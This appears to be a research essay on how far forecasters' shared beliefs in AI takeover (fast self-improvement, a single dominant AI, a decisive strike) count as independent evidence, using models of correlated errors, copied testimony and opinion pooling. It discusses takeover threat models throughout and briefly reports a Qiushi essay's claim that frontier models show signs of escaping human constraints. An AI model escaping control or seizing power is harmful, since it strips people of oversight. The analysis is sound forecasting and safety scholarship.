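Holden Karnofsky knew the early case for AI risk in detail before he accepted any of it. In 2012 he published a long critique of Yudkowsky's institute on LessWrong, arguing among other things that developers could build AI as a tool that gives advice instead of an agent that pursues goals. Explaining his change of mind in 2016, he wrote that no established field had clear expertise in the risks of advanced AI, so AI researchers' lack of concern was weaker evidence against those risks than he had supposed. By then he had spent years working with effective altruists, so he was hardly an outsider, and both the arguments and the people around him may have influenced him. He did not adopt all of the associated beliefs, since his later essay on copies of human-level AI defended something like a sudden takeover without rapid self-improvement.

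Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio built their careers and reputations independently of LessWrong. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on neural networks. In May 2023, after leaving Google, Hinton told *The New York Times* that he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. He had come to suspect that digital intelligence had an important advantage over biological intelligence in sharing knowledge. Thousands of copies of a model can each learn something different and share it almost at once, while people have to explain things to one another in words.

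Hinton had heard the older arguments long before 2023. In 2015, *The New Yorker* described a conversation in which he told Bostrom that he didn't expect such AI before 2070. He also remarked that less intelligent things had no good record of controlling more intelligent ones. So he already accepted part of the case for worrying, and in 2023 he mainly changed his view of how soon it would matter.

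Hinton's confidence in machine learning also came before his alarm. Robert Wright (2026), a journalist, quotes a 2018 lecture in which Hinton explained that language systems work better if they acquire linguistic knowledge by themselves than if people build it in. A person can evidently believe for years that a general learning method will outperform human designs without expecting an AI takeover soon.

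Bengio has described a similar change. He had come across arguments about dangerous AI earlier but gave them little attention while human-level AI seemed decades away. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made him reconsider. He later proposed an international network of laboratories to develop defensive AI against rogue systems. Such a network would be little use if the first rogue AI far surpassed everyone else's AI within days, so he presumably thinks others might be able to restrain it.

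Both men therefore accepted the general risk, and Hinton has often put the chance of an AI takeover at 10% to 20%. Neither based his public warnings on all three takeover beliefs. This is some evidence against the shared-reasoning explanation, since people who conclude that AI will become much more intelligent than humans might be expected to adopt the other beliefs too. But the argument for all three also assumes that self-improvement brings high returns and that rivals can't close the leader's lead. Hinton's point about copies supports neither assumption, because a competitor's models can share what they learn just as easily.

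The two men's reputations can also lead people to accept a conclusion without knowing the reasons for it. In October 2026, Nicolas Miailhe, a co-founder of the organisation AI Safety Connect, told the Chinese news outlet The Paper that pioneers including Hinton and Bengio put the risk from AI at 20% (*米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？*, 2026, "Miailhe: if AI had a 20% chance of destroying humanity, what should we do?"). He compared this figure with the risks accepted in aviation and medicine, which are far below 1%, and called for cooperation between the United States and China. The interview could alarm a reader without explaining how a takeover might happen.

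### The essay in *Qiushi*

Three weeks after that interview, a similar warning appeared in *Qiushi*, the theory journal of the Chinese Communist Party. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals people do not expect and even threaten human survival. Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) ("What practical challenges does global AI governance face?"), a digest on the journal's website, repeated the passage later that month, so the editors apparently did not consider it a mistake.

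The passage is a single sentence in a long essay, mostly about deepfakes, attacks on power grids, military accidents and the gap between rich and poor countries. Qing Yuan gave no timescale for the explosion and described neither a singleton nor a decisive strike. Qing Yuan did criticize concentrated power, but meant that a few developed countries have 87% of large AI models. The essay recommends that governments build trust gradually, beginning with less sensitive matters such as climate warnings and disaster relief, and leave industry room to innovate. Someone who expected a superintelligence to seize the world within days would probably have recommended something more urgent.

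The essay is probably not independent of the Western literature, since the idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to Good. It names no source for the warning, which could have come from Bostrom, from news about Hinton or from Chinese officials. Miailhe noted that a Chinese safety framework published in September 2026 had already mentioned loss of control over AI. The LessWrong writer jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that some Chinese readers take "intelligence explosion" to mean a looser "intelligence burst". On that reading, the essay contains hardly any of the beliefs in the takeover cluster. jacquesthibs also reports that some may regard the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy.

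Chinese companies are a clearer case of holding some of these beliefs without the others. jacquesthibs reports that the AI company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea". Yet jacquesthibs has the impression that such companies expect human-level AI without taking superintelligence very seriously. If so, they accept Good's starting premise but not the conclusion he drew from it.

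### Responses to the progress of 2025 and 2026

AI then improved faster than most people on either side had expected. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

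Not everyone who expected a fast takeoff was too cautious in their predictions, however. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) reported in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace their own scenario predicted. In July they raised the figure to about 75%. At the 65% pace, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence, which they had placed in 2027, would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Their decision to publish a result that counts against their scenario suggests that they treat it as a forecast rather than an article of faith.

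Christiano seems to have moved too, coming closer to Yudkowsky on takeoff speed. In the comments on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, a LessWrong post about Yudkowsky's list of dangers, one participant reported a recent conversation in which Christiano gave a slow takeoff only a 40% chance. Even if the report is accurate, it doesn't mean that he now expects foom, because a takeoff that isn't slow by his definition can still last a few years.

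He had also made a small bet with Yudkowsky, who thought it somewhat more likely than he did that an AI would soon win the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2025, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a Google DeepMind system scored 35 out of 42, the standard for a gold medal. The result favours Yudkowsky only slightly, because their estimates had not been far apart.

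Other participants in the same discussion thought Christiano had the better record overall. One had agreed with him years earlier and had found it completely implausible that an AI would improve itself within days or months before anything comparable existed. That commenter said that deferring to their understanding of MIRI's writing would have led them to make bad predictions. AI companies now use AI heavily in their own research, and no sudden leap has yet followed, which fits Christiano's picture of gradual self-improvement. But Todd notes that AI has not yet had large effects on economic output or employment. Yudkowsky had predicted something similar, because he expected regulation to delay useful products until shortly before the end.

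The progress counts more heavily against one of Hanson's reasons for doubt. He had told AI Impacts that the AI boom of the time did not look different from earlier ones, which ended in disappointment. But his argument that advances leak to rivals doesn't depend on the boom fading. By July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of $100 billion, which superforecasters had not expected them to pass by the end of the year. Rapid progress had so far produced at least two large competitors.

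A correct forecast of progress therefore doesn't confirm the singleton or the decisive strike. Alexander summarized Christiano as expecting steady growth and Yudkowsky as expecting steady growth until people suddenly die, and added that "these worlds look the same until you are dead". Suppose someone started with the following invented probabilities for three possible futures, and thought the rapid progress of 2025 and 2026 had an 80% chance in each of the first two and a 20% chance in the third.

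| Future | Before the progress | After the progress |
|---|---|---|
| Fast AI progress ending in a sudden takeover by one AI | 20% | 32% |
| Fast AI progress with many competing AIs | 30% | 48% |
| Slow AI progress | 50% | 20% |

The sudden takeover becomes more likely only because slow progress has become less likely. Competing AIs are still one and a half times as probable as a takeover by one AI, as they were before the news. Someone who had already ruled out slow progress would have no reason to change their estimate of a takeover.

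## How many independent forecasters the agreement amounts to

If a hundred forecasters expect foom, their agreement is evidence for it, but it may be no stronger than agreement between two or three independent forecasters. The effective number of forecasters is the number of independent forecasters who would provide as much information as the actual group. It depends on how often the members make the same mistakes, which is different from how often they agree.

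### Correlated errors

Good forecasters agree because they are all close to the truth. In *Belief Dependence* (2019), the philosopher Zach Barnett describes two students who each get five out of six yes-or-no logic questions right. Even if neither copies the other, their answers must match at least two-thirds of the time. An observer who took all agreement as a sign of copying would therefore trust the most accurate students least.

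Agreement loses its value when people tend to be wrong in the same direction on the same questions. Error correlation measures this tendency. At 0, one forecaster's error tells an observer nothing about another's, and at 1, the errors of equally accurate forecasters always match. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed how to convert a group with correlated errors into a smaller number of independent forecasters. If n forecasters are equally accurate and every pair has the same error correlation r, their effective number is

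n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula comes from comparing the errors of two averages. Suppose each forecaster's error has variance s², a measure of its typical size. The average of m independent forecasts has error variance s²/m, and the average of n forecasts whose errors have pairwise correlation r has error variance s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The two are equal when m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r).

| Error correlation | 10 forecasters | 100 forecasters | 1,000 forecasters | Upper limit (1/r) |
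|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

The limit exists because each forecaster's error has a part that everyone shares and a part of its own. Averaging cancels out the individual parts but leaves the shared part. When r is 0.25, the shared part makes up a quarter of the variance, so even a million forecasters are no better than four independent ones. Clemen and Winkler described such limits as "remarkably low". Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, express the result as the value of adding one more forecaster, which is usually very small.

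The formula is only a rough guide to the takeover beliefs. It describes estimates of a quantity, such as next year's inflation, whereas foom is an event that either happens or doesn't. It also assumes that all forecasters are equally accurate, but some know much more about foom than others.

Economists can measure r because they forecast the same quantities repeatedly. *On the Wisdom of Crowds* (2025) uses the size of professional forecasters' errors, and how strongly those errors depend on one another, to explain why averaging more of their forecasts helps less and less. Nobody can measure r for an AI takeover, which will happen once or never. Each forecaster will have at most one error, and a correlation can't be calculated from a single pair of errors.

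We can't infer r from the spread of the forecasts either, because the spread reflects only the part of each person's error that others don't share. If a hundred people all put the probability of foom between 55% and 65%, their errors may be small, or they may share a large one. Questions with known answers are better evidence. Superforecasters and AI experts both expected too little AI progress in 2025 and 2026, so forecasters from different backgrounds can err in the same direction about AI. But forecasters who share an error about benchmark scores may not share one about whether an AI could defeat an army.

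### Why experts make the same mistakes

In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu (2009) built a model in which each expert sees a set of cues, such as medical tests or past share prices, weights each one and adds some random error. The correlation between two experts depends on the number of cues, the correlation between the cues, how unevenly each expert weights them, how similar the experts' weights are, and the size of their random errors. The correlation between the cues usually matters most. If all the cues point the same way, experts will agree even if they weight the cues differently.

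They tested the model on 16 fantasy baseball players, who judged the value of unnamed professionals from a few statistics. The judgments had an average correlation of 0.88 in the group whose statistics were most strongly correlated (0.74), and 0.61 in the group whose statistics were least correlated (0.27). The model ranked all four groups correctly, though the groups were tiny and one of them judged pitchers instead of batters.

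Earlier studies had also found high correlations between experts. The average was 0.60 among 13 managers and salespeople at *Time* magazine who forecast how many advertising pages it would sell. Correlations ranged from 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, from 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and from 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. Some of this agreement must come from accuracy, so putting these figures straight into the formula would exaggerate r. But accuracy doesn't seem to explain most of it. Broomell and Budescu calculated the lowest correlation that two experts of a given accuracy could have. In every case they plotted, the correlation their model predicted was at least halfway from that minimum to perfect agreement.

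The cues in the debate about foom include human evolution, the speed of computers compared with neurons, and the history of earlier inventions. If two forecasters both learned these cues from Yudkowsky, who was arguing for foom, the cues probably favour foom, and the forecasters will tend to agree however they weigh them. If they weigh them differently, they may feel that they reached their conclusions separately.

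An observer can therefore learn more from one person with different information than from many more people with the same information. Ten forecasters with an error correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.8 independent ones. Adding ten more like them would raise this only to 1.9. Adding one equally accurate outsider whose errors are unrelated to theirs would raise it to 2.8 if her forecast got about 35% of the total weight, but only to 2.2 if all eleven forecasts were weighted equally. Clemen and Winkler (1986) used this kind of weighted average for economic forecasts, basing the weights on both the size of the errors and their correlations.

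### Evidence, checks and copies

People may agree about foom because each has their own evidence, because each has checked the same argument, or because they copied someone. An engineer who has watched AI systems speed up research and an economist who has studied how quickly inventions spread have separate evidence. Five philosophers who examine the same essay share one argument, but their verdicts are evidence of whether it is sound. Someone who repeats the essay's conclusion without examining it adds no new evidence and no check on the argument.

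Suppose, as an invented example, that an argument for foom has a 30% chance of being sound before anyone examines it. A careful checker accepts it 80% of the time if it is sound and 40% of the time if it isn't, so each independent acceptance doubles the odds, which start at 3 to 7. Five independent acceptances multiply the odds by 32, to about 14 to 1, which is a 93% probability that the argument is sound. If one person checks and accepts it and four others copy that person, the odds only double, and the probability is 46%. An observer who mistook the copies for independent checks would still estimate 93%.

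Separate evidence can also justify more confidence than checking the argument can. Suppose foom has a probability of 80% if the argument is sound and 20% if it isn't. After five independent checks, the probability of foom is 76%, and no number of further checks can raise it past 80%, though new evidence about foom itself could.

Many real cases fall between a check and a copy. *The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) gives the example of two friends who both predict a thunderstorm. One friend's prediction raises a listener's probability from 50% to 68%. The other friend's prediction raises it to 82% if the two saw different weather reports, and to 76% if they saw the same one. The second prediction still adds evidence when the report is shared, because either friend might have got the report wrong, and their agreement makes it more likely that it did predict a storm.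 But the report is right only 80% of the time, so the listener's probability could never exceed 80%, however many people had seen it. Similarly, a hundred readers can make an observer certain of what Yudkowsky argued without making her certain that he was right.

### Whether followers add anything

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how someone who knows little about a subject should choose between experts who disagree, and whether it makes sense to side with the majority. He imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. If X is the guru, Y is a follower and H is the claim they both accept, the strength of their joint support for H is

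P(X and Y accept H | H) / P(X and Y accept H | not H) = [P(X accepts H | H) / P(X accepts H | not H)] × [P(Y accepts H | X accepts H, and H) / P(Y accepts H | X accepts H, and not H)]

The fraction for X measures how much evidence the guru's opinion provides, and the fraction for Y measures how much the follower's agreement adds. If Y copies the guru whether or not the guru is right, the fraction for Y is 1 and the follower adds nothing. The same is true of a follower who accepts only 40% of the guru's claims, if that figure is the same for true claims and false ones. Goldman called such a follower a "non-discriminating reflector".

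By this rule, a reader who agrees with Yudkowsky about foom adds evidence only if she would have been less likely to agree had he been wrong. Goldman thought she could meet this condition by reaching the belief independently, as a second eyewitness does, or by listening to Yudkowsky's reasons, thinking of objections he had not considered, and finding that they failed. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people may treat experts as independent until they have a reason not to. Goldman disagreed, because the same person so often influences everyone in a field.

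David Coady, in *When experts disagree* (2006), denied that Goldman's principle is true in general. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas* ("Disagreement and deference to experts"), explain his main point, that people who are bad at a subject may be good at judging who is good at it. For example, people who can't predict the weather may trust a forecaster because they know her record, and their trust is evidence that she can predict it.

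Jennifer Lackey went further in 2013, arguing that we don't need a special rule against counting dependent opinions. In her view, a follower's agreement adds some support if he considers whether his source is reliable and watches for signs of error. If he just repeats whatever he hears, he is forming beliefs irrationally, which is enough reason to give his opinion no weight.

Barnett accepts part of this. Suppose Beth gets five out of six answers right in a logic exam, and Chad copies her but catches and corrects half of her mistakes. If their answers to a question match, the probability that the answer is right rises from 83% to 91%. But Barnett thinks Lackey's other cases fail to separate two pieces of information. If Chad copies Beth without checking because he has found her to be a good logician, his good opinion of her is evidence for her answer. That evidence would remain if he missed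 the exam, so his copied answer adds nothing. Barnett's rule is that an opinion adds nothing if an observer who knew the source's opinion could have predicted it with certainty.

We can use his distinction to decide how to count Yudkowsky's followers. A reader who studied Yudkowsky's record and decided to trust him provides some evidence that he is reliable. If she then takes his word for foom, the singleton and the strike, her agreement on those three claims adds no further evidence.

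How much a person's trust in Yudkowsky counts as evidence also depends on why she trusts him. Suppose an observer thinks he is equally likely to be right 90% of the time or 50% of the time on such questions. His word alone would then make the observer 70% confident of a claim. Now suppose five people judge him independently, and each is twice as likely to trust him if he is the more reliable kind of forecaster. If all five trust him, the observer's confidence should rise to about 89%, and no number of such people could raise it above 90%. If they trust him because he writes well about reasoning, and he would write just as well either way, the observer's confidence should stay at 70%.

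### Flaws that every checker misses

The five independent checks were powerful because five people are unlikely to miss the same flaw by chance. But a flaw may be hard for all five to see, perhaps because it concerns something nobody has discovered yet, or because the checkers all had the same training.

Suppose that if the argument for foom has a flaw, there is a 25% chance that no checker can see it, and that checkers then accept the argument as often as they would a sound one. The probability that five checkers all accept the argument is 0.8⁵, or 32.8%, if it is sound, and 0.25 × 0.8⁵ + 0.75 × 0.4⁵, or 9.0%, if it is unsound. The likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the acceptances are if the argument is sound than if it is unsound, falls from 32 to 3.7. Five acceptances now raise the probability that the argument is sound to only 61%, and a thousand would raise it to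 only about 63%.

Some flaws may even make an argument more persuasive than a sound one, for instance when its author leaves out a complication that readers would have objected to. If every checker is certain to accept an argument with such a flaw, the probability that five checkers all accept an unsound argument is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.4⁵, or 25.8%. The likelihood ratio is then only about 1.3, compared with 1.45 after a single acceptance, so the other four acceptances make the argument slightly less credible. From the seventh acceptance on, the agreement counts against the argument, because someone would probably have objected to a sound one by then.

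| What five acceptances consist of | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the argument is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent checks | 32 | 93% |
| One check and four copies | 2 | 46% |
| Five checks, with a 25% chance that any flaw is invisible | 3.7 | 61% |
| Five checks, with a 25% chance that any flaw persuades everyone | 1.3 | 35% |

Forecasters who share the same reasoning aren't independent either, even if they have never met. If a hundred people each work out the takeover beliefs from the view that intelligence is one general quantity, and that view is wrong, they may all be wrong about foom, the singleton and the strike.

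In Barnett's example, millions of people judge a chicken's sex by the way it struts, and one woman, Dawn, judges by how it moves its head. Both methods are right 90% of the time. One day the millions judge a chicken male and Dawn judges it female. Barnett thinks an observer should consider both answers equally likely, even if each of the millions discovered the strut method independently, because everyone who used it was bound to get the same answer.

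Nobody in Barnett's example can misapply a method, but people make mistakes in long arguments about AI, and extra checkers catch some of them. His observer also knows how reliable the methods are. Nobody knows how reliable the view that intelligence is a single quantity is, so if many people had arrived at it separately, that would be some evidence for it.

Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann have raised a similar problem for votes. Condorcet's jury theorem says that a majority vote becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows, provided that the voters are independent and each is right more often than not. Dietrich and Spiekermann object that voters share causes of error, such as misleading evidence, even if they never talk to one another. Suppose the evidence is helpful 80% of the time, giving each voter a 70% chance of being right, and misleading 20% of the time, giving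 each a 30% chance. A single voter is then right 62% of the time. As more voters are added, the majority's chance of being right approaches 80% but never exceeds it.

*Dependent philosophical majorities and the skeptical argument from disagreement* applies jury theorems to disputes among philosophers and points out that neither side in the debate over numbers had estimated how much dependence harms a group. The same is largely true of the debate about AI forecasters.

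Evidence from more varied sources isn't always stronger. Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, discusses models in which two reports from one source are stronger evidence than one report from each of two sources. Suppose an instrument has a 10% chance of being perfect and otherwise gives a positive result at random 30% of the time. Two positive results from this instrument, in two tests of the same hypothesis, have a likelihood ratio of 2.2. One positive result from each of two such instruments gives a combined ratio of only 1.9. A random instrument would seldom give two positive results, so the repetition suggests that this one works.

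The exception disappears in a model by the philosopher François Claveau, where a faulty instrument gives the same answer every time and two independent sources are always better than one. A forecaster with a mistaken theory of intelligence is more like this instrument, since the theory could lead him to answer yes to many questions about a takeover. His consistency would then not be evidence that the theory is right.

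Checkers with different blind spots can protect a group from invisible flaws. *Value of independence between experts* argues that groups with a wider range of critical viewpoints are less likely to accept a false hypothesis. In the example with invisible flaws, the argument is 63% likely to be sound if ten checkers from one community accept it, and 85% likely if five of the ten come from another community with unrelated blind spots. Economists who study innovation or engineers who build chip factories might provide the second set of checks on the case for foom.

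### When people who reject the argument leave

The calculations so far assume that the observer hears from everyone who checked the argument. Suppose instead that 100 people check it, of whom 80 accept it if it is sound and 40 if it isn't, and that those who reject it lose interest and leave. Everyone who remains accepts the argument whether or not it is sound, so their unanimity has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence of soundness. Barnett's rule was about copying and shared methods, but it gives the same result here, because anyone who knew that the doubters leave could have predicted the unanimity.

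The observer needs to know how many people left, because she should expect to find 40 believers whether 50 people checked a sound argument or 100 people checked an unsound one. Members may not be able to tell her, since people who give up on an essay halfway through rarely announce it.

Some doubters stay, as Hanson and Christiano did. Suppose three-quarters of those who reject the argument leave. If the argument is sound, 80 of the remaining 85 people accept it, or 94%. If it is unsound, 40 of the remaining 55 accept it, or 73%. An observer who found that 73% of a community accepted the argument might count that in its favor, even though most of the people who checked the argument had rejected it.

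### Pooling forecasts when nobody knows the correlation

An observer who knows exactly what evidence forecasters share can count it once. *Combining Overlapping Information* studies this problem for experts whose shared information makes their opinions dependent. Suppose foom starts at even odds, a published experiment favours it by 3 to 1, and two forecasters each have private evidence that favours it by 2 to 1. Each reports odds of 6 to 1. Multiplying their reports gives 36 to 1, but this counts the experiment twice. The right answer is 3 × 2 × 2, or 12 to 1.

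Observers usually don't know what forecasters share. Pilditch and colleagues point out that people can give matching reports because they saw the same evidence, because they conferred, or because they have similar backgrounds. The agreement may look the same in each case, though each needs a different correction.

The problem is harder with a third friend, Danny, who has talked to both of the friends who predicted a storm and tells the listener only his own conclusion. How much she should believe him depends on whether he noticed that they had seen the same weather report. Pilditch and colleagues show that a standard Bayesian network can't work this out for her, because she has to supply the value of Danny's report herself before the network can use it. They conclude that people can't, in general, know exactly how strong testimony is in a social network. Most members of an online forum about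 AI are in Danny's position, because they report conclusions they formed partly by listening to one another.

Another approach is to choose the rule that does best under the worst possible correlation between sources. In *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2023) consider a decision maker who knows how good each source is but not how the sources are related. They prove that if there are two possible states of the world and two possible actions, she can do no better by this standard than to follow the best source and ignore the others. A foundation using this rule to decide whether to fund a project that is useful only if foom happens would therefore rely only on its most reliable forecaster.

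When there are more options, using more sources can help. In one of the paper's examples, an investor can buy either, both or neither of two assets, each of which makes money in only one of two states. If she relies on one source for both decisions, her expected payoff is 2.3. If she uses a different source for each asset, she can guarantee 2.6. But with two states and n actions, a decision-maker never needs more than n − 1 sources, however many are available.

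This rule is extremely cautious. If the forecasters' errors have a correlation of only 0.25, someone who follows it discards almost three-quarters of the information a hundred of them could give her. But it shows that a person can have good reason to disregard a large crowd even if every member is well informed.

### How to weigh a list of forecasters

Suppose an observer gives the argument for foom a 30% chance of being sound, and then sees a list of 20 people who accept it. She should ask each person how they came to accept it and which objection they find strongest. One of the 20 is a well-known author, 13 say they trust him, and six say they checked the argument themselves.

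She can then count the independent checks. If she takes everyone's answers at face value, there are seven, the author's and those of the six. If the social-origin explanation is right, even the six may have borrowed the author's judgment without noticing, so she should count only his check, though she can give his followers some extra weight if they had good grounds for thinking him reliable. If the shared-reasoning explanation is right, perhaps all 20 worked through the argument, including those who credit the author out of modesty, so she should count 20.

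In each case she must also allow for a flaw that all the checkers would miss. The table gives the probability that the argument is sound, using the acceptance rates from the earlier example and three values for the chance that, if the argument has a flaw, all the checkers would miss it.

| How she reads the list | 10% chance | 25% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check and 19 copies | 44% | 41% | 36% |
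| Seven checks and 13 copies | 80% | 63% | 46% |
| Twenty checks | 81% | 63% | 46% |

Whether there were seven checks or 20 hardly matters. Without invisible flaws, 20 checks would have made her more than 99.999% sure, so the chance of a shared blind spot affects her confidence far more than the number of checks. Once she has found a few people who really did check the argument, she will learn more by showing it to someone with different training than by finding more people like them. If she thinks the explanations are equally likely after seeing the list, she can average the results. With a 25% chance of an invisible flaw, the average is 52%.

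She should also look for people who examined the argument and rejected it. If there are 30 of them and everyone checked independently, only 20 of 50 people accepted the argument, which is what she should expect if it has a visible flaw. But she has to treat the critics the same way as the believers. If all 30 critics were copying Hanson and all 20 believers were copying the author, she has one independent check on each side, which gives the argument a 24% chance of being sound.

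If she can't question anyone, the cautious choice is to rely on the forecaster she trusts most and treat the other 19 as copies.

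## What the clustering implies for the joint probability of a takeover

A sudden takeover by a single AI requires foom, a singleton and a decisive strike. The chance of all three depends on whether these events tend to happen together, not on whether people tend to believe in them together. The shared-reasoning explanation gives a reason to expect both the events and the beliefs to go together, while the social-origin explanation accounts only for the beliefs.

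### When the premises share a cause

The three beliefs can be treated as premises of an argument for a takeover. Suppose, as an invented example, that the view of intelligence behind them has a 30% chance of being right, and that each premise has an 80% chance of being true if the view is right and a 10% chance if it is wrong. Suppose also that the premises are otherwise independent.

If there is a 30% chance of a case in which each of three premises is 80% likely, and a 70% chance of a case in which each is 10% likely, then each premise has an overall chance of 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 31%. Multiplying the three overall chances together gives 0.31³, or about 3%. The correct calculation multiplies within each case before combining them, which gives 0.3 × 0.8³ + 0.7 × 0.1³, or about 15%.

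| Outcome | If the view is right | If the view is wrong | Overall | If the premises were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three premises are true | 51.2% | 0.1% | 15% | 3% |
| All three premises are false | 0.8% | 72.9% | 51% | 33% |

Multiplying the premises' separate probabilities gives too low an answer because it ignores that each premise, if true, makes the others more likely. If an observer learned that foom had happened, she would raise her probability for the view of intelligence from 30% to 77%, and for a singleton from 31% to 64%. If she learned that a singleton had also formed, she would be 96% sure of the view and would give a strike a probability of 78%. Multiplying the 31% probability of foom by 64% and 78% gives 15% again.

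The shared cause also makes it more likely that none of the premises is true, lowering the chance that at least one is true from 67% to 49%. This should reassure anyone who thinks that any one of the three events would be a disaster.

The premises may also affect one another directly, since a large lead makes a strike easier but less urgent. If "strike" means a permanent seizure of the whole world by one AI, the singleton is no longer a separate condition. In the example, the probability of a takeover would then be the chance of foom and a strike together, which is 20%.

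### When the beliefs only spread together

Now suppose that each premise still has a 31% chance of being true, but the three are independent. Half of a community has copied an author who believes all three, and the other half has copied an author who rejects all three. Anyone's opinion on one premise perfectly predicts their opinions on the others, yet the chance that all three are true is still 3%. An observer who assumed that the premises were as closely connected as the opinions would put that chance at 31%, about ten times too high.

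Political opinions show how strong such a correlation can be. In *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?*, the philosopher Joshi cites a survey of 406 online participants on nine American political issues, most of which he considers unrelated. Support for a higher minimum wage correlated at 0.44 with the belief that police unfairly target African Americans. Height and weight correlate about as strongly among male college students, but the survey result is no reason to think that either political claim makes the other more likely to be true.

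Joshi contrasts such issues with the work of an engineer who plans a Moon landing using the wrong value for the Moon's gravity. That one mistake will make many of her calculations wrong. If the shared-reasoning explanation is right, a mistake about intelligence will likewise make many of a forecaster's beliefs about a takeover wrong.

The philosopher Hedden argues in *The Rational Partisan* that clustering can itself be evidence that unrelated claims are true or false together. In his model, some people copy all their answers from a randomly chosen leader. Everyone else thinks independently and is right more often than not on each question. Suppose the independent thinkers are right 60% of the time. On three yes-or-no questions, 21.6% of them will get all three right. Each combination with one mistake will account for 14.4%, each with two mistakes for 9.6%, and the one with three mistakes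 for 6.4%. The independent thinkers therefore cluster around the truth without following anyone.

Hedden concludes that if people form two clusters, one probably consists of followers and the other of independent thinkers who are right about everything. If this applied to people who accept all three takeover premises and people who reject all three, the premises would probably be either all true or all false. An observer who had thought the premises independent and given each a 50% chance would raise the probability that all three are true from 12.5% to nearly 50%.

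However, Hedden assumes that the independent thinkers in the model don't share mistakes. Forecasters who learned about AI from the same essays may cluster around a shared error, and both clusters may consist mostly of followers. Hedden therefore assumes much of what is in dispute about the takeover cluster.

Even if the beliefs cluster for social reasons, the premises may not be independent. To find out whether they are, someone would have to study how quickly rivals could copy an AI's advances, or how much an AI could do without laboratory experiments, rather than count which forecasters agree.

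### Averaging a divided panel

The same issue arises when an organizer combines forecasts. Suppose half of a panel gives each premise a 90% chance, the other half gives each 10%, and everyone treats the premises as independent.

| Panel | Each premise | All three premises |
|---|---|---|
| Believers | 90% | 72.9% |
| Sceptics | 10% | 0.1% |
| Average | 50% | 36.5% |

Averaging the members' joint probabilities gives 36.5%, but averaging their probabilities for each premise and then multiplying those averages gives 0.5³, or 12.5%.

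The higher figure is appropriate if the panel is divided over a single view of intelligence and each side is equally likely to be right. If foom happened, the believers would probably have been right about intelligence, so the organizer should also trust them about the singleton. In the averaged forecast, learning that foom had happened raises the probability of a singleton from 50% to 82%. The organizer should make this change because she doesn't know which view is correct, though no member would, since each has already settled on one.

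The lower figure applies if each side holds its beliefs together only because people copied them as a set. A faction that is right about foom is then no more likely to be right about the singleton, and the organizer faces three separate questions, each with even odds. She would still need to raise the figure if she found a direct argument that one premise makes another more likely.

Linear pooling, or ordinary averaging, can create dependence that no member of the group believes in. Pettigrew (2017), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, reports this as a standard objection to the method. Geometric pooling avoids the problem here. For each combination of outcomes, such as foom and a singleton without a strike, the organizer takes the geometric mean of the members' probabilities, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. For this panel, all eight combinations are equally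 likely after pooling, so the joint probability is 12.5%.

Whether that is an improvement depends on why the members agree that the premises are independent. *Peer Disagreement and Independence Preservation* (Wagner, 2011) notes that people have often recommended that a pooled forecast keep every case of independence that all the experts accept. *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (2013) considers a weaker rule that covers only the basic events, not complicated combinations of them. But if the panel is divided over one view of intelligence, even the weaker rule is too strong, because the members agree that the premises are independent once that view is settled, and the organizer hasn't settled it.

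Dietrich and List (2017), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two*, propose making the estimate of dependence a separate step. A group that wants the probability of rain and heat together would first pool its opinions about rain and about heat, then combine the results using an estimate of how the two are correlated. If each of the three takeover premises has a 50% chance, and all three are as likely to be true together as false together, the calculation is

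joint probability = (1 + 3c) / 8

where c is the correlation between any two of the premises. With no correlation the answer is 12.5%, with a correlation of 0.3 it is 24%, and with a correlation of 0.64 it is 36.5%. The organizer can choose a value in between if she thinks that the panel's division comes partly from reasoning and partly from copying. But c must describe the events. The correlation between the panel members' answers is 1, and using that figure would give 50%, which is too high under either explanation.

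Dietrich and List warn that agreement about a compound claim may be spurious. For example, one forecaster might give foom a 90% probability, the singleton 90% and the strike 10%, while another gives them 10%, 90% and 90%. Both would put the joint probability at 8.1%, even though they disagree sharply about foom and the strike.

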